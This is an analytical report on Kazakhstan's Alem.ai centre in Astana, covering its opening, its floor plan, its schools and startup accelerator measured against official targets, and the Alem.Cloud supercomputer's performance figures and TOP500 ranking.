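# Alem.ai, Kazakhstan's International Centre for Artificial Intelligence in Astana

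## What Alem.ai is, who set it up and who runs it

Alem.ai, in full the International Artificial Intelligence Center Alem.ai, is a state-backed centre in Astana, the capital of Kazakhstan. It houses AI schools, a startup programme, research laboratories, a museum and a government project office in the glass sphere that was the centrepiece of EXPO 2017, the city's international exhibition. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev declared the centre open in October 2025, and its operators scheduled its opening to the general public for April 2026.

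Three other things have nearly the same name as the centre (*alem* is Kazakh for "world"). Alem.Cloud is the national supercomputer, which is in a government data centre. AlemLLM is the national large language model, a text-generating system made to work in Kazakh. The Alem.ai Foundation is a non-profit body that runs schools, including two inside the centre. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Presidential Address 2024*, a progress report from the months before the centre opened, states that Alem.Cloud had started in July and that outside users could already work with AlemLLM. Visitors to the centre can use the supercomputer without knowing it, at a self-service counter for government and business services where an assistant called alem.gpt runs on Alem.Cloud's chips, according to GOV.KZ's *NVIDIA Founder and CEO Visits Astana for the First Time* (2026).

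The centre, the computer and the model all serve a policy of sovereign AI, a state's ability to run AI on data, models and computers it controls. Tokayev argued for this policy at the first meeting of his AI Development Council, where he called AI a matter of sovereignty and of the future of coming generations, as Kupbayeva reported in *Tokayev on AI*.

### From proposal to opening

Tokayev proposed the centre in his state-of-the-nation address of 2 September 2024. He wanted a National Center for Artificial Intelligence in the capital by the following year, open to schoolchildren, students, researchers and entrepreneurs, according to The Astana Times' *National Center for Artificial Intelligence to Open in Astana, Announces President Tokayev*.

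The sphere and the word "international" were added to the plan three months later. On 11 December 2024 Tokayev visited Astana Hub, the state-supported technology park that fills much of the centre today. The Astana Times article *President Tokayev Presents Key Steps for Kazakhstan's Digital Transformation* reports that officials showed him the concept of an "Alem.AI" centre in the sphere. Kazinform's *President Tokayev shares his vision of AI promotion in Kazakhstan* says he suggested giving the centre an international status and making it a key institute for AI in the region. "International" here describes the people and companies the centre was meant to attract, since Tokayev spoke of talent from around the world and offices for foreign technology companies, not of other states as members.

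A week later the press service of the Ministry of Digital Development, Innovation and Aerospace Industry (2024) published a fuller plan in *The International Artificial Intelligence Center will open in Astana*. The centre would have 20,000 square metres of space, with a planned use for each floor, and would open in 2025. Zhaslan Madiyev, then the digital minister, presented the project at the Digital Almaty 2025 forum to an audience that included heads of government from nine countries, among them Russia, Iran and Uzbekistan, according to Astana Hub's *Zhaslan Madiyev Presents the International AI Center alem.ai to EAEU Prime Ministers*.

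Alem.ai opened in stages. On 2 October 2025, at the Digital Bridge forum in Astana, Tokayev said the centre would open that day and called it "a factory of ideas and innovation", according to Tengrinews' *President Tokayev announces the launch of Alem.ai*. He returned for a second, much fuller ceremony on 24 April 2026. There he opened TUMO Astana, a free centre where teenagers learn digital and creative skills, and launched by video link regional campuses of Tomorrow School, a free AI and programming school for adults. Astana Hub's account of the visit announced that the general public could come in from 28 April. *EXPO-2017 Complex* (Mukhatzhanova, 2026), a guide for visitors to the city, is consistent with that advance notice, since by 25 June it described the centre's museum and cinema as part of the sphere.

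It is less clear what was working between the two ceremonies, because the hosts tended to describe the centre to guests in terms of what was planned. When Tokayev showed President Ilham Aliyev of Azerbaijan around on 21 October 2025, Aliyev's office listed a public space, Tomorrow School, a startup campus and research laboratories. It gave the same targets for them that the ministry had published ten months earlier, and reported no results. On another tour, with the president of Hungary, Tokayev looked at startups' products, including sensor insoles that analyse how athletes move and software that takes over doctors' paperwork, according to Astana Hub.

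There is firmer evidence for a few parts. Astana Hub reported that Turkey's vice-president, Cevdet Yılmaz, saw the museum and the cinema, so both were ready for official guests before the public came in. TUMO Astana must also have started before its official opening, since 1,300 pupils had already begun by the day Tokayev opened it. Tomorrow School had been teaching since October 2024, but not necessarily in the sphere. Astana Hub's *Tomorrow School* gives its address as pavilion B1 on Mangilik El Avenue, whereas GOV.KZ in October 2026 placed the main campus at Alem.ai. The date of the move is unclear. On this evidence, the October 2025 opening was largely ceremonial, and for some months afterwards the centre was mainly used to show delegations around, with teaching under way by the spring.

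### The building and its floors

The sphere, Nur Alem, is 80 metres across and 100 metres high. During EXPO 2017, which ran from June to September on the theme "Future Energy", it housed a museum on that theme, with floors for solar, wind, water and other kinds of energy. The museum stayed open after the exhibition. Tengrinews' *EXPO in Astana seven years later* reported that it still charged 1,500 tenge for entry, while visitors complained online that many exhibits no longer worked. The museum closed in 2025, and the conversion followed that year. The location was practical because Astana Hub and the digital ministry already had their offices on the EXPO grounds.

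The sphere has eight floors. The table compares the ministry's December 2024 plan to the list Astana Hub published with its account of Tokayev's April 2026 visit.

| Floor | Plan, December 2024 | Use, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public space for lectures, job fairs and hackathons; AI museum | Public space introducing AI and Astana Hub |
| 2–3 | TUMO school, with 206 seats on one floor and 348 on the other | TUMO Astana |
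| 4 | Tomorrow School | Tomorrow School |
| 5 | Tomorrow School | Apple training centre and a game-development centre (both due in May 2026); AI research university |
| 6 | Campus for AI startups | Campus for AI startups, with Astana Hub's accelerator |
| 7 | Research laboratories; talks with foreign companies about offices | Laboratories and offices of large technology companies, none named |
| 8 | Government technology and a situation centre | AI-driven government: a situation centre for analysing and managing state processes |

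Most of the plan was kept. Ordinary visitors see the first floor, which contains more than the table lists. Its Museum of Singularity traces the idea of AI from seventeenth-century philosophy to current generative models, and its AI Cinema shows AI-made films on a 180-degree projection. Astana Hub also describes a robotics zone and a children's zone, where a neural network animates the drawings that children make on the walls. The museum also displays a 1998 NVIDIA graphics card, which the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, signed when he toured the centre in October 2026.

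Tomorrow School lost one of its two floors. The fifth floor went to an Apple training centre, a game-development centre with the games company Playrix, and the new AI research university, which opened in October 2026 as Qazaq AI Research University (QAIRU).

The plan and the building differ most on the seventh floor. In December 2024 the ministry was negotiating over space for Google, the messaging company Telegram, the blockchain network TON, the cryptocurrency issuer Tether and the ride-hailing company inDrive. In another presentation before the opening, published by Astana Hub, Madiyev spoke of a "preliminary agreement" for a Google engineering training centre and laboratories from "Apple Vision", TON, Telegram and Presight, an Abu Dhabi AI company. Kazakh firms such as Kaspi and Freedom were to join them, so that companies could hire students, set them real tasks or buy proven startup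 products. The April 2026 list still places the laboratories and offices of "Big Tech" on this floor, but it describes their research in the future tense and includes no company names. The AI ministry's news on GOV.KZ for September and October 2026 does not mention a Google, Telegram, TON or Tether laboratory in the building either.

Apple is the only foreign company named in that agreement with a documented place at the centre, which is for training rather than research. On 17 March 2026, Astana Hub announced a programme at Alem.ai to prepare certified trainers in app development for Apple's platforms. Presight's chief executive presented the company's smart-city system to Tokayev during the April visit, but that does not show that Presight has a laboratory there. Some of the other companies may be near the sphere rather than in it, since Presight and inDrive already had offices in Astana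 Hub's premises in 2024.

Most of the partners that have arrived were not on the early lists. In October 2026 Ghent University in Belgium and Astana Hub announced a joint laboratory for AI and mathematics at Alem.ai. The laboratory's first projects are personalised learning and early screening for Parkinson's disease. That month Balaji Srinivasan, the founder of Network School, a community for technology entrepreneurs, said that its members had moved to a campus at the centre. A third partner, the AI infrastructure company Firebird, has an agreement with the AI ministry to create Firebird Labs Kazakhstan there, according to the office of the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan.

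### Who does what

Tokayev is the centre's founder and patron. He proposed it, approved the concept of putting it on the EXPO site and announced both openings.

The Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development (the AI ministry), which Tokayev created by decree in September 2025, sets the centre's direction and negotiates with companies and foreign partners. Madiyev, who had promoted the project as digital minister, heads the ministry and is also a deputy prime minister. In April 2026 he reported to Tokayev on the centre's work.

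Astana Hub appears to do most of the practical work. Its accelerator is the main programme on the sixth floor, it launched Tomorrow School, and it is the partner of Apple and Ghent University. Its chief executive is Magzhan Madiyev, who shares a surname with the minister. Astana Hub is legally an "autonomous cluster fund", separate from the ministry. The Alem.ai Foundation is also separate, and Astana Hub describes it as a non-profit corporate foundation whose key projects are Tomorrow School and TUMO Astana. The Ministry of Science and Higher Education is also involved, since its minister, Sayasat Nurbek, presented the concept of the research university.

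There is also a board of trustees, but little about it is public. Mastercard's *AI in Kazakhstan 2025* lists Bayan Konyrbayev among its experts as deputy chair of the board of trustees of "Alem.ai". This could mean the centre or the foundation, though a foundation is more likely to have trustees. The listing may be out of date, because in October 2026 the AI ministry introduced an official of the same name as deputy chief executive of the Alatau City Authority.

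In its account of Huang's tour, the most prominent visit of the autumn, the ministry named the two ministers and the chief executive of Astana Hub, but no head of Alem.ai. Astana Hub is the Kazakh partner in the arrangements with Apple and Ghent University, and the AI ministry signed the agreements with Firebird and Network School. This suggests that Alem.ai is a building and a set of programmes under one name, and perhaps not a legal entity. A founding decree or an entry in the company register could show otherwise.

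It is also unclear who owns the centre and who pays for it. In 2024, before the conversion, the national company QazExpoCongress managed the EXPO buildings but did not necessarily own them, and Tengrinews reported that their upkeep used no money from the state budget. Neither the ministry, in its December 2024 plan, nor Astana Hub, in its April 2026 account, gave the cost of the conversion or said who pays to run the centre. Birbayeva (2026), in *Kazakhstan Advances Regional AI Ambitions Through New Technology Hub*, wrote that the government had "invested heavily" in Alem.ai and four other projects but gave no figure, so public money probably paid for at least part of the centre.

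Nearly everything known about the centre's origins comes from the people who built it. A ministry is a good source for dates, mandates and its own intentions, but a poorer one for use and results. In December 2024, for example, the ministry planned to attract about 10,000 people, and by April 2026 Astana Hub was describing the centre as "able to reach up to 10,000 people annually". The first figure is a target and the second is a capacity, so neither shows how many people came.

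## What the schools and startup programmes have produced

The figure of 10,000 people has a different meaning in each official text. In The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Seeks to Attract 10,000 AI Specialists Annually*, it is the number of AI specialists the country hopes to attract through the centre each year. In April 2026, Astana Hub gave 10,000 as the centre's yearly capacity, which is a looser measure because the people a centre "reaches" can include families who visit the museum. In a list of aims for the centre, Astana Hub instead gives 10,000 as a total for 2030 and counts professionals "engaged" with the centre, from IT experts to business leaders. Depending on the version, the centre could be close to the target or thousands of people short of it every year.

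The other targets are easier to check. Astana Hub's list includes training 1,000 AI specialists a year, launching 100 AI startups and supporting 10 research projects. The list gives no period for the startups, but by April 2026 Astana Hub described the aim as up to 100 a year. According to Astana Hub, the minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, expected TUMO Astana to teach 5,000 to 6,000 children a year and Tomorrow School to take about 1,000 students a year. Tomorrow School was therefore probably the intended source of the 1,000 specialists. The largest target, $5 billion of AI exports by 2029, depends on the whole Kazakh technology industry, not only the centre.

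By late 2026 the schools and the startup programme were well below their yearly targets, although the centre had fully opened only in April. Research had barely begun, and the Ghent University laboratory announced its first two projects only in October.

### Tomorrow School

Tomorrow School takes citizens over 18, including people who have never programmed. Astana Hub describes it as a school without teachers. Students work through projects on a platform from 01 Edu, an international provider, and learn from one another.

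Applicants first play a game that tests logic and memory. Those who do well enough enter a 26-day intensive course called the "Pool", from which the organisers choose the students. The main curriculum takes 18 months and includes more than 50 practical projects, according to GOV.KZ. It covers machine learning, computer vision, language models and building models into products, and ends with a specialisation such as AI engineering or cybersecurity. The campus is open around the clock so students can keep their jobs.

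By April 2026 the school had received 21,618 applications, held 12 selection rounds and had 418 students on the main course, or 1.9% of applications. By October it had held 15 rounds and admitted 493 people. In *Inside Kazakhstan's push to become a regional AI centre* (2026), an Al Jazeera report reprinted by Grenada Chronicle, Astana Hub's managing director, Valeria Tio, put the share at under 2% of 25,000 applications and attributed it to strict selection. A low admission rate can also mean that many applicants never turn up. At the school's new regional campuses, only 1,954 of 6,367 applicants, or 31%, took part in the selection. If the share in Astana is similar, the school admits about one in sixteen of those who take part.

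The school admitted its 493 students over two years, or about 250 a year, a quarter of the planned number. Teaching began in October 2024, so the first students could not have finished an 18-month curriculum before about spring 2026. Al Jazeera wrote that the hub had "trained" 500 people, but this is so close to the number admitted that it must include people who are still studying. Neither Al Jazeera nor the ministry gave a number of graduates.

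The ministry reports that 79 students found IT jobs during their training, or 16% of the 493 admitted. It is hard to know whether that is a good result. The figure may make the school look worse than it is, because many students are partway through the course and may not be looking for work yet, including as many as 75 who joined after April. It could also make the school look better than it is, because 49% of students combine their studies with full-time or part-time work, and the ministry does not separate those who already worked in IT from those who changed profession. The average student is 27, so some probably had relevant experience before they applied.

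Even better record-keeping would not show how many students found IT work because of the school. People who pass a logic test and then get through 26 days of intensive programming are likely to be more able and more determined than most job-seekers, and some would have found IT work without the school. Tio's example of a barista in the hub's cafeteria who became a developer after a year of study shows that the school can work for someone, but not how often it does. A fair test would compare the students with applicants who narrowly failed the Pool. If 16% of those applicants also found IT jobs over the same period, the school would have made little difference to employment, but if only 5% did, most of the 79 could reasonably credit the school. Without such a comparison, the counts show only that there is demand for free training and that some students find work.

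The regional network is too new to judge. The April launch covered 14 regions, counting the city of Shymkent as one. By October, campuses were operating in 12 of them, hosted by universities, colleges and IT hubs. Their Pools opened in September.

### TUMO Astana and the shorter courses

Teenagers aged 12 to 18 can apply to TUMO Astana without taking an entrance test. They come before or after school and choose among 11 subjects, including generative AI, programming, robotics, animation and digital music. Astana Hub counted 1,300 pupils in April 2026, the latest exact figure and about a quarter of the 5,000 to 6,000 a year that it and Madiyev had expected. Al Jazeera wrote in September of "hundreds of schoolchildren", which is too vague to show whether the number had risen or fallen.

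The target of 5,000 to 6,000 pupils a year is less ambitious than it looks. The ministry's plan had 554 seats on the two TUMO floors, or about one for every ten pupils. That could work if each child comes for a few hours a week or for part of the year, but it would not be comparable to a year of ordinary schooling. Pupils are supposed to leave with a portfolio of finished digital products. The number who have done so would be a better measure of the teaching than enrolment, but Astana Hub has given only enrolment figures. Astana Hub says it also plans branches in Almaty, Aktobe and the Akmola region.

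ML School Kazakhstan, a free two-year machine learning course for more advanced students, started at the centre in November 2026. Yandex Qazaqstan, the Kazakh arm of the internet company Yandex, runs it with Astana Hub and Alem.ai, and the organisers chose 32 people from more than 800 applicants, according to Astana TV's *ML School Kazakhstan начала подготовку первых 32 специалистов по AI* (2026). Some of the first group had already built models for analysing CT scans, recognising Kazakh speech and assessing credit risk. The course could help the centre produce the kind of AI engineers that a beginners' school cannot, but because these students were already specialists when they arrived, their later careers will be weak evidence of what the course achieved.

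The centre also teaches managers. It ran the AI Leaders course with Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, and a class graduated in June 2026, according to Kazakhstanskaya Pravda's *В Астане выпустили крупнейший в Центральной Евразии поток лидеров ИИ* (2026). GOV.KZ reports more than 800 participants from over 150 organisations in nine countries.

The Apple training centre and the game-development centre with Playrix were both due to start in May 2026, but the AI ministry's long October overview of AI training does not mention either centre or anyone who has trained there.

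The most carefully checked figure is the attendance at HackAlem AI, a hackathon held in Astana on 23 September 2026. Guinness World Records counted 2,415 participants, which beat the 2,089 at a Google event in Hyderabad in December 2025. Staff scanned badges at entry and exit, and the adjudicator counted only people who worked on a project and stayed for the required time. Participants had only a few hours to build prototypes, however, and the attendance figure does not show whether any of the projects went further. The centre shared the event with other organisers and partners, including two ministries, the city government, Astana Hub, OpenAI and NVIDIA.

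### Qazaq AI Research University

QAIRU began when Tokayev asked for a specialised AI research university, citing the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in the United Arab Emirates as a precedent, according to Akorda, the website of the president's office. The university's rector, Sapar Toksanov, said in Kazakhstanskaya Pravda's *Кадры для ИИ-индустрии* (2026) that it went from an idea to a first intake in four months. This fits the public record, since the science minister presented the concept to Tokayev only in April.

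The university offers two bachelor's programmes, AI Nation and Physical AI (AI that controls robots and other machines), and four master's programmes. A bachelor's degree takes three years. Students are expected to build a simple working product after their first year, form teams in the second and have their own project by graduation. Toksanov wants them to study AI through its applications rather than as a separate subject. Lenovo has opened a campus at the university for computer vision work, and Samsung has helped design a course that leads to an industry certificate. The university also plans three research laboratories.

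The planned first intake was 600 people: 400 bachelor's students, 308 of them on state grants, 100 master's students, and 100 employees of the sovereign wealth fund Samruk-Kazyna on an MBA course. The science minister, Sayasat Nurbek, gave these figures, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Rolls Out AI Education From School to University* (2026). Kursiv (2026) had reported an earlier plan for up to 500 students. The first academic year has begun, according to Astana.kz's *The first university focused on artificial intelligence has begun operations in Astana*, but it is unclear how many students enrolled or how many academic staff teach them.

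Accounts of the university differ on some basic facts. Kazakhstanskaya Pravda wrote that bachelor's students learn in Kazakh and English, while The Times of Central Asia wrote that they learn entirely in English. Astana Hub's floor list puts the university on the fifth floor of the sphere, but The Times of Central Asia places it on the EXPO site alongside Alem.ai. The university has 600 people and only part of one floor, so it probably uses other buildings as well. If so, counting all of its students as the centre's would overstate the centre's numbers. The first three-year students will not graduate until 2029.

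### AI'preneurs and the target of 100 startups

AI'preneurs, the startup accelerator on the sixth floor, is free and lasts 14 weeks. Applicants need professional expertise but not a team or an idea, according to Astana Hub. In the first four weeks, participants learn to test a business idea and look for co-founders. Their teams then have ten weeks to build a simple version of a product, find customers and make their first sales. The programme ends with a "Demo Day" in front of investors.

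Each team gets a workspace and a "tracker", a coach who follows its progress and holds regular board meetings. Teams can also use AlemPlus, a platform with cloud computing and the graphics chips that most AI models run on. Participants from outside Astana get housing for the second stage. According to Astana Hub, the best teams may also receive early investment under a SAFE, a contract in which an investor pays now for shares issued at a later funding round.

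| Cohort | Applications | People selected | Teams formed | Startups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2024 | 250 | 50 | 21 | 9 |
| Second, 2025 | 360 | 54 | 20 | 13 |
| Third | 350 | 70 | Not published | 13 |
| Fourth, May to August 2026 | 468 | 74 | Not published | 16 |

The figures for the first two cohorts, in which 41 teams formed and 22 finished, come from Astana Hub (2025). For the third, Astana Hub gave the numbers of applications and places. The figure of 13 startups is the official total of 35 minus the 22 from the first two cohorts, but Astana Hub named only 12 in its account of the third cohort's Demo Day. Applications for the three cohorts add up to 960, so the figure of more than 1,400 that Astana Hub gave in April 2026 probably included early applications for the fourth.

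The first three cohorts together therefore produced about a third of one year's target. The programme moved to Alem.ai only in 2026, according to Astana Hub (2026), so the 35 startups that Astana Hub listed under the sixth floor in April had all come out of its older premises. The centre itself has produced the 16 startups of the fourth cohort. Astana Hub (2026) offered the fifth cohort in Almaty, and the sixth was due to run in Astana from mid-September to December. If the sixth produces as many startups as the fourth, the centre will have launched 32 in 2026.

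Astana Hub counts a startup when its team finishes the programme, and it has not published how many of the 35 are still in business. Astana Hub (2026) describes two success stories: STIKER.AI, which automates paperwork for tax consultants and has entered the US market, and re:create, which makes tools for social-media content and has raised $150,000.

The startups have brought in little money. By the start of the fourth cohort, graduates of the first three had made $590,000 in sales and "pre-sales" and raised more than $400,000 in investment, or roughly $11,000 per startup. Most of the investment went to the first cohort, which had raised over $350,000 by the time the second finished. Astana Hub wrote that all nine teams in the first cohort received state funding from the Seed Money programme, while The Astana Times put the number at six.

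Pre-sales can include orders that customers have not yet paid for. The fourth cohort's results are more informative because Astana Hub reported actual sales and agreed deals separately. The 16 startups had $28,300 in actual sales, an average of under $1,800 each, and another $56,700 in agreed deals. Two of them, Uniqore.ai and Mineral Intelligence, received "soft commitments" totalling $75,000 from Astana Hub's own venture fund, which are weaker evidence of quality than money from an outside investor. Low sales are normal for companies three months old, but they mean it is too early to call the cohort a commercial success.

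One of the 16, QRown.AI, which makes an AI waiter for restaurants, came from a team of Tomorrow School students. The centre's planners intended students to go from the school to startups, so this is a good sign. It is harder to establish whether the accelerator creates companies that would not otherwise exist, because it selects experienced professionals who already want to start one. As with the school, the right comparison is with applicants who just missed a place.

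### Higgsfield and the national programmes

Kazakhstan's most successful AI company is Higgsfield, which makes video-generation software and is the country's first "unicorn", a private startup worth more than $1 billion. Alem.ai itself is unlikely to have contributed to its success. Higgsfield's founders started the company before the centre opened, and GOV.KZ's *Kazakhstan Presented Its First Country AI Report* dates its unicorn status to 2025, when the centre had only just held its first ceremony.

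Astana Hub has a better claim to credit for Higgsfield. Al Jazeera credited it with helping to incubate the company, and Higgsfield's chief executive, Alex Mashrabov, said in October 2026 that the company became a unicorn "primarily thanks to the ecosystem and the conditions created here". He was speaking at an awards ceremony that Astana Hub had helped to organise, and he did not specify what help Higgsfield had received. Tax relief may have been part of it. Al Jazeera reported that the hub's resident companies pay no tax and give 1% of their income to the hub, but it is unclear whether Higgsfield was a resident.

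Higgsfield also affects the national investment figures. Venture investment in Kazakh AI projects rose from about $14 million in 2023 to $73 million in 2025, a year of record funding rounds. The first three AI'preneurs cohorts together raised less than 1% of the 2025 total, over a longer period, so the rise in investment is not evidence that the accelerator works.

The same caution applies to training, because the ministry presents Tomorrow School's results alongside those of much larger national programmes. AI-Sana, for university students and young researchers, issued certificates to 706,023 students in its first stage. Tech Orda, which gives people vouchers for private IT schools, has had about 11,500 graduates since 2022. AI Qyzmet has trained about 55,000 civil servants. Tech Orda is older than the proposal for the centre, and AI-Sana works through universities across the country, so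 their totals reflect national training policy rather than Alem.ai's work. Tomorrow School is much smaller, with 493 students, but its 18 months of projects are a far bigger commitment than a certificate course, so its student count is not directly comparable with AI-Sana's certificate total.

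## The national supercomputer and the centre's access to it

Students at Tomorrow School learn to build AI models, and the startups on the sixth floor sell products that run on them. Both need GPUs (graphics processing units), but the government's main supply is in the data centre that houses Alem.Cloud, not in the sphere. Alem.Cloud is easy to confuse with the centre, and its entry in TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest publicly known computers, links to the centre's website.

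### The machine and its operator

National Information Technologies JSC (NIT, also called NITEC), a state company under the AI ministry, runs Alem.Cloud. The chips arrived in May 2025 and the machine started in July, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan's First Supercomputer*. The government repurposed one of its data centres to house the machine, according to primeminister.kz's *Establishing an AI Ecosystem with a Supercomputer*. The site has a Tier III rating, so staff can service the power and cooling systems without switching the computers off.

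During a visit by Abu Dhabi's crown prince, the Abu Dhabi company Presight signed an agreement with the digital ministry to establish the cluster, according to Astana Hub. But Presight does not appear to have sold the hardware. The ministry told The Astana Times that the project went ahead under an agreement between NIT and NVIDIA's official global distributor. In GOV.KZ's *Kazakhstan entered the TOP 100 supercomputers in the world*, the ministry credits Presight with helping to design computing clusters and develop the AI ecosystem. Presight therefore looks more like an adviser than a supplier or part-owner, though the text of its agreement could show a larger role.

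The machine consists of HPE Cray XD670 servers from the American manufacturer Hewlett Packard Enterprise. Each has two 48-core Intel processors and eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. A 400-gigabit-per-second network connects the servers and lets them write directly to each other's memory, according to NITEC's *National supercomputing cluster "Alem.Cloud" included in the ranking*. GPUs that train a large model together have to exchange results at every step, so a slow connection would slow the training. Software from the German company SUSE divides the servers into virtual machines, so many users can share them.

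### Two exaflops or 20 petaflops

The ministry told The Astana Times that the machine had a peak of "up to two exaflops in FP8 format", or two million trillion operations a second. TOP500 lists the same computer at a measured 20.48 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second), about a hundredth as much. The ministry's figure is not a measurement, and it counts a different kind of arithmetic from the TOP500 figure.

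FP8 is a format that stores each number in 8 bits, which is coarse but precise enough for much of the arithmetic in AI models. According to NVIDIA's specification, the H200 has a peak of 3.96 petaflops in FP8, so 512 of them have a combined peak of 2.03 exaflops. These figures include the speedup from "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. It works only if two of every four numbers in the relevant part of the model are zero, and most models do not have that pattern. Without sparsity, the combined peak halves to about one exaflop, and real programs run well below that.

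The TOP500 figure comes from Linpack, a test in which the computer solves a large set of linear equations with 64-bit numbers, the precision that many engineering and climate calculations need. Alem.Cloud solved a set with 2,375,680 unknowns. This takes about 8.9 × 10¹⁸ operations (two-thirds of the cube of the number of unknowns), so at 20.48 petaflops the run took about seven minutes.

Most of the hundredfold gap comes from the number format. By NVIDIA's specification, an H200 is 59 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic with sparsity as in 64-bit arithmetic. The Linpack run also reached only about two-thirds of the chips' 64-bit peak and probably used fewer than 512 GPUs. One exaflop is the more useful ceiling for AI work, while the Linpack result is mainly useful for comparing the machine with others. The minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, gave The Astana Times a comparison that matches neither figure.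 He said the machine does in a second what eight billion people, each solving one equation a second, would do in over four days, which works out to about three petaflops.

### How many chips there are

The published counts of servers and GPUs differ.

| Basis for the count | Servers | GPUs | FP8 peak with sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ministry (servers); The Astana Times (servers and GPUs) | 64 | 512 | 2.03 exaflops |
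| NITEC's description of the machine | 62, at eight GPUs each | 496 | 1.96 exaflops |
| Inference from the TOP500 core count | 58 | 464 | 1.84 exaflops |

The first GPU count is from The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Expands Supercomputer and Data Center to Boost National AI Infrastructure*, and the second is from NITEC's *National Supercomputer*. The third is calculated from TOP500's figure of 66,816 "cores" for Alem.Cloud, which includes both CPU cores and the 132 computing blocks inside each H200. Each server has 96 CPU cores and eight H200s, or 96 + 8 × 132 = 1,152 cores in TOP500's count. Dividing 66,816 by 1,152 gives exactly 58 servers, which hold 464 GPUs.

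The same method works on other machines. AI-Farabium, a supercomputer in Almaty owned by the national telecoms operator Kazakhtelecom, has 57,600 cores, from which the method gives 50 servers and 400 GPUs. Время's *NVIDIA высоко оценила «Казахтелеком» за развитие ИИ-инфраструктуры* (2026) reports that NVIDIA also counts 400 H200s at Kazakhtelecom. The method gives exactly 38 servers for davinci-2, an Italian machine with the same HPE servers.

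All three server counts for Alem.Cloud could be right. NIT may have installed 64 servers, offered 62 to users and run the test on 58, using the others to manage the cluster or keeping them as spares. This is a guess, because NIT has not explained the difference, but the highest and lowest counts differ by only about 10%, which matters little in practice.

The ministry's claim that the Linpack result came from "independent testing" is more misleading. According to NITEC, NIT's own specialists tuned the network and software for the test, ran it with international partners, and then applied to join the list. The result is still believable, because it comes to 44 teraflops (trillion operations a second) per chip on 464 GPUs, compared with 45 for AI-Farabium and 47 for davinci-2.

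### What the machine could train

These speeds can be used to estimate how large a language model the machine could train. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a token is a word or a piece of one. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, so training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token.

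Large models usually train in 16-bit arithmetic, in which an H200 has a peak of 989 teraflops without sparsity. Well-run training reaches about 40% of the peak. A month of work by all 496 GPUs then gives:

496 × 989 teraflops × 0.4 × 30 days ≈ 5 × 10²³ operations

Training a model with 70 billion parameters takes 6 × 70 billion, or 420 billion, operations per token, so the month would cover about 1.2 trillion tokens. That is about 17 tokens per parameter, close to the common rule of thumb of 20 for getting the most out of a fixed amount of computing.

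By this measure, Kazakhstan can train a respectable model of its own. Matching large companies would be hard, because they train for much longer than the rule of thumb suggests. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on that many tokens would occupy all of Alem.Cloud for about a year.

El.kz's *Kazakhstan enters global top 100 supercomputers* (2026) goes further, saying the machine can train models with "tens or even hundreds of billions of parameters". Tens of billions is realistic. A conventional model with 250 billion parameters would take more than a year to train at 20 tokens per parameter, so to reach hundreds of billions, the developers would have to adapt an existing model or use a design that activates only part of the model at a time.

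These estimates also assume that one project has the whole machine. If NIT gave a project the whole machine for a month, universities, startups and government services would have no computing time that month.

### The ranking and the other supercomputers

Alem.Cloud entered the TOP500 in 86th place in November 2025. By June 2026 it had fallen to 104th with the same result, as other computers overtook it. OpenNET's *Опубликована 68 редакция рейтинга самых высокопроизводительных суперкомпьютеров* (2026) reports that the result needed for the top 100 rose to 22.74 petaflops in the November 2026 list, so Alem.Cloud is still outside the top 100 unless NIT has submitted a better result. Only 27 new systems joined that list, so Alem.Cloud is probably between 104th and 131st.

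The ministry also called it the most powerful computing platform in "Kazakhstan and the Eurasian region". This is wrong if the region includes Russia, where Yandex has a 21.53-petaflop machine, according to TOP500 (2026). HPE (2025) called its system the most powerful in Central Asia, a narrower claim that is consistent with the TOP500 list.

AI-Farabium is almost as fast.

| | Alem.Cloud | AI-Farabium |
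|---|---|---|
| Operator | NIT | Kazakhtelecom |
| City | Astana | Almaty |
| Started | July 2025 | October 2025 |
| H200 GPUs | 464 to 512 | 400 |
| Linpack result | 20.48 petaflops | 17.93 petaflops |
| Theoretical 64-bit peak in TOP500 | 25.34 petaflops | 26.84 petaflops |
| Rank, November 2025 | 86th | 103rd |
| Rank, June 2026 | 104th | 122nd |

AI-Farabium has the higher theoretical peak despite having fewer GPUs. The two operators seem to have assumed different peaks for the same chip, about 67 teraflops for AI-Farabium and 55 for Alem.Cloud. The two machines perform almost equally well per chip, so the table does not show that Alem.Cloud is more efficient.

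Officials also give AI-Farabium a speed of 1,500 petaflops. Like Alem.Cloud's two exaflops, this is a peak FP8 figure with sparsity, since 400 H200s reach about 1,580 petaflops by that measure.

A third supercomputer is due in Kosshy, a town just outside Astana. In April 2026 Kazakhtelecom's chair, Bagdat Mussin, said it would start in November and be three times as powerful as AI-Farabium (Usmanova, *Kazakhstan to launch new supercomputer in Kosshy city*, 2026). In June the head of Samruk-Kazyna, the sovereign wealth fund whose group includes Kazakhtelecom, reported to President Tokayev on a new supercomputer, probably the same one, planned to start in October (Forbes.kz, *Токаеву доложили о запуске нового суперкомпьютера в Казахстане*, 2026). On 23 October Tokayev said a third machine with "very high" performance was still being prepared for launch (Rossiyskaya Gazeta, *Уже третий суперкомпьютер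 планируют запустить в Казахстане*, 2026). It is unclear whether it has started since.

The Kosshy machine's chips may already be installed. Besides its 400 H200s, Kazakhtelecom has installed 480 of NVIDIA's newer B300 GPUs in Astana and Almaty, as *Казахстан расширит мощности ИИ ЦОД на чипах NVIDIA* (ServerNews, 2026) reported from NVIDIA's blog. By NVIDIA's specifications, 480 B300s have an FP8 peak of about 4.3 exaflops with sparsity, nearly three times AI-Farabium's 1,500 petaflops. This fits Mussin's description of the Kosshy machine well, but neither he nor NVIDIA has said that these are its chips.

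If they are, the new machine could be the country's best for AI and still be missing from TOP500. NVIDIA designed the B300 for low-precision arithmetic and gave it very little 64-bit capacity. The 480 chips have a combined 64-bit peak of about 0.6 petaflops, while the slowest computer on the November 2026 list reached 2.85. A country's position on the list can therefore be a poor guide to how much AI work its computers can do.

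### AlemLLM and alem.gpt

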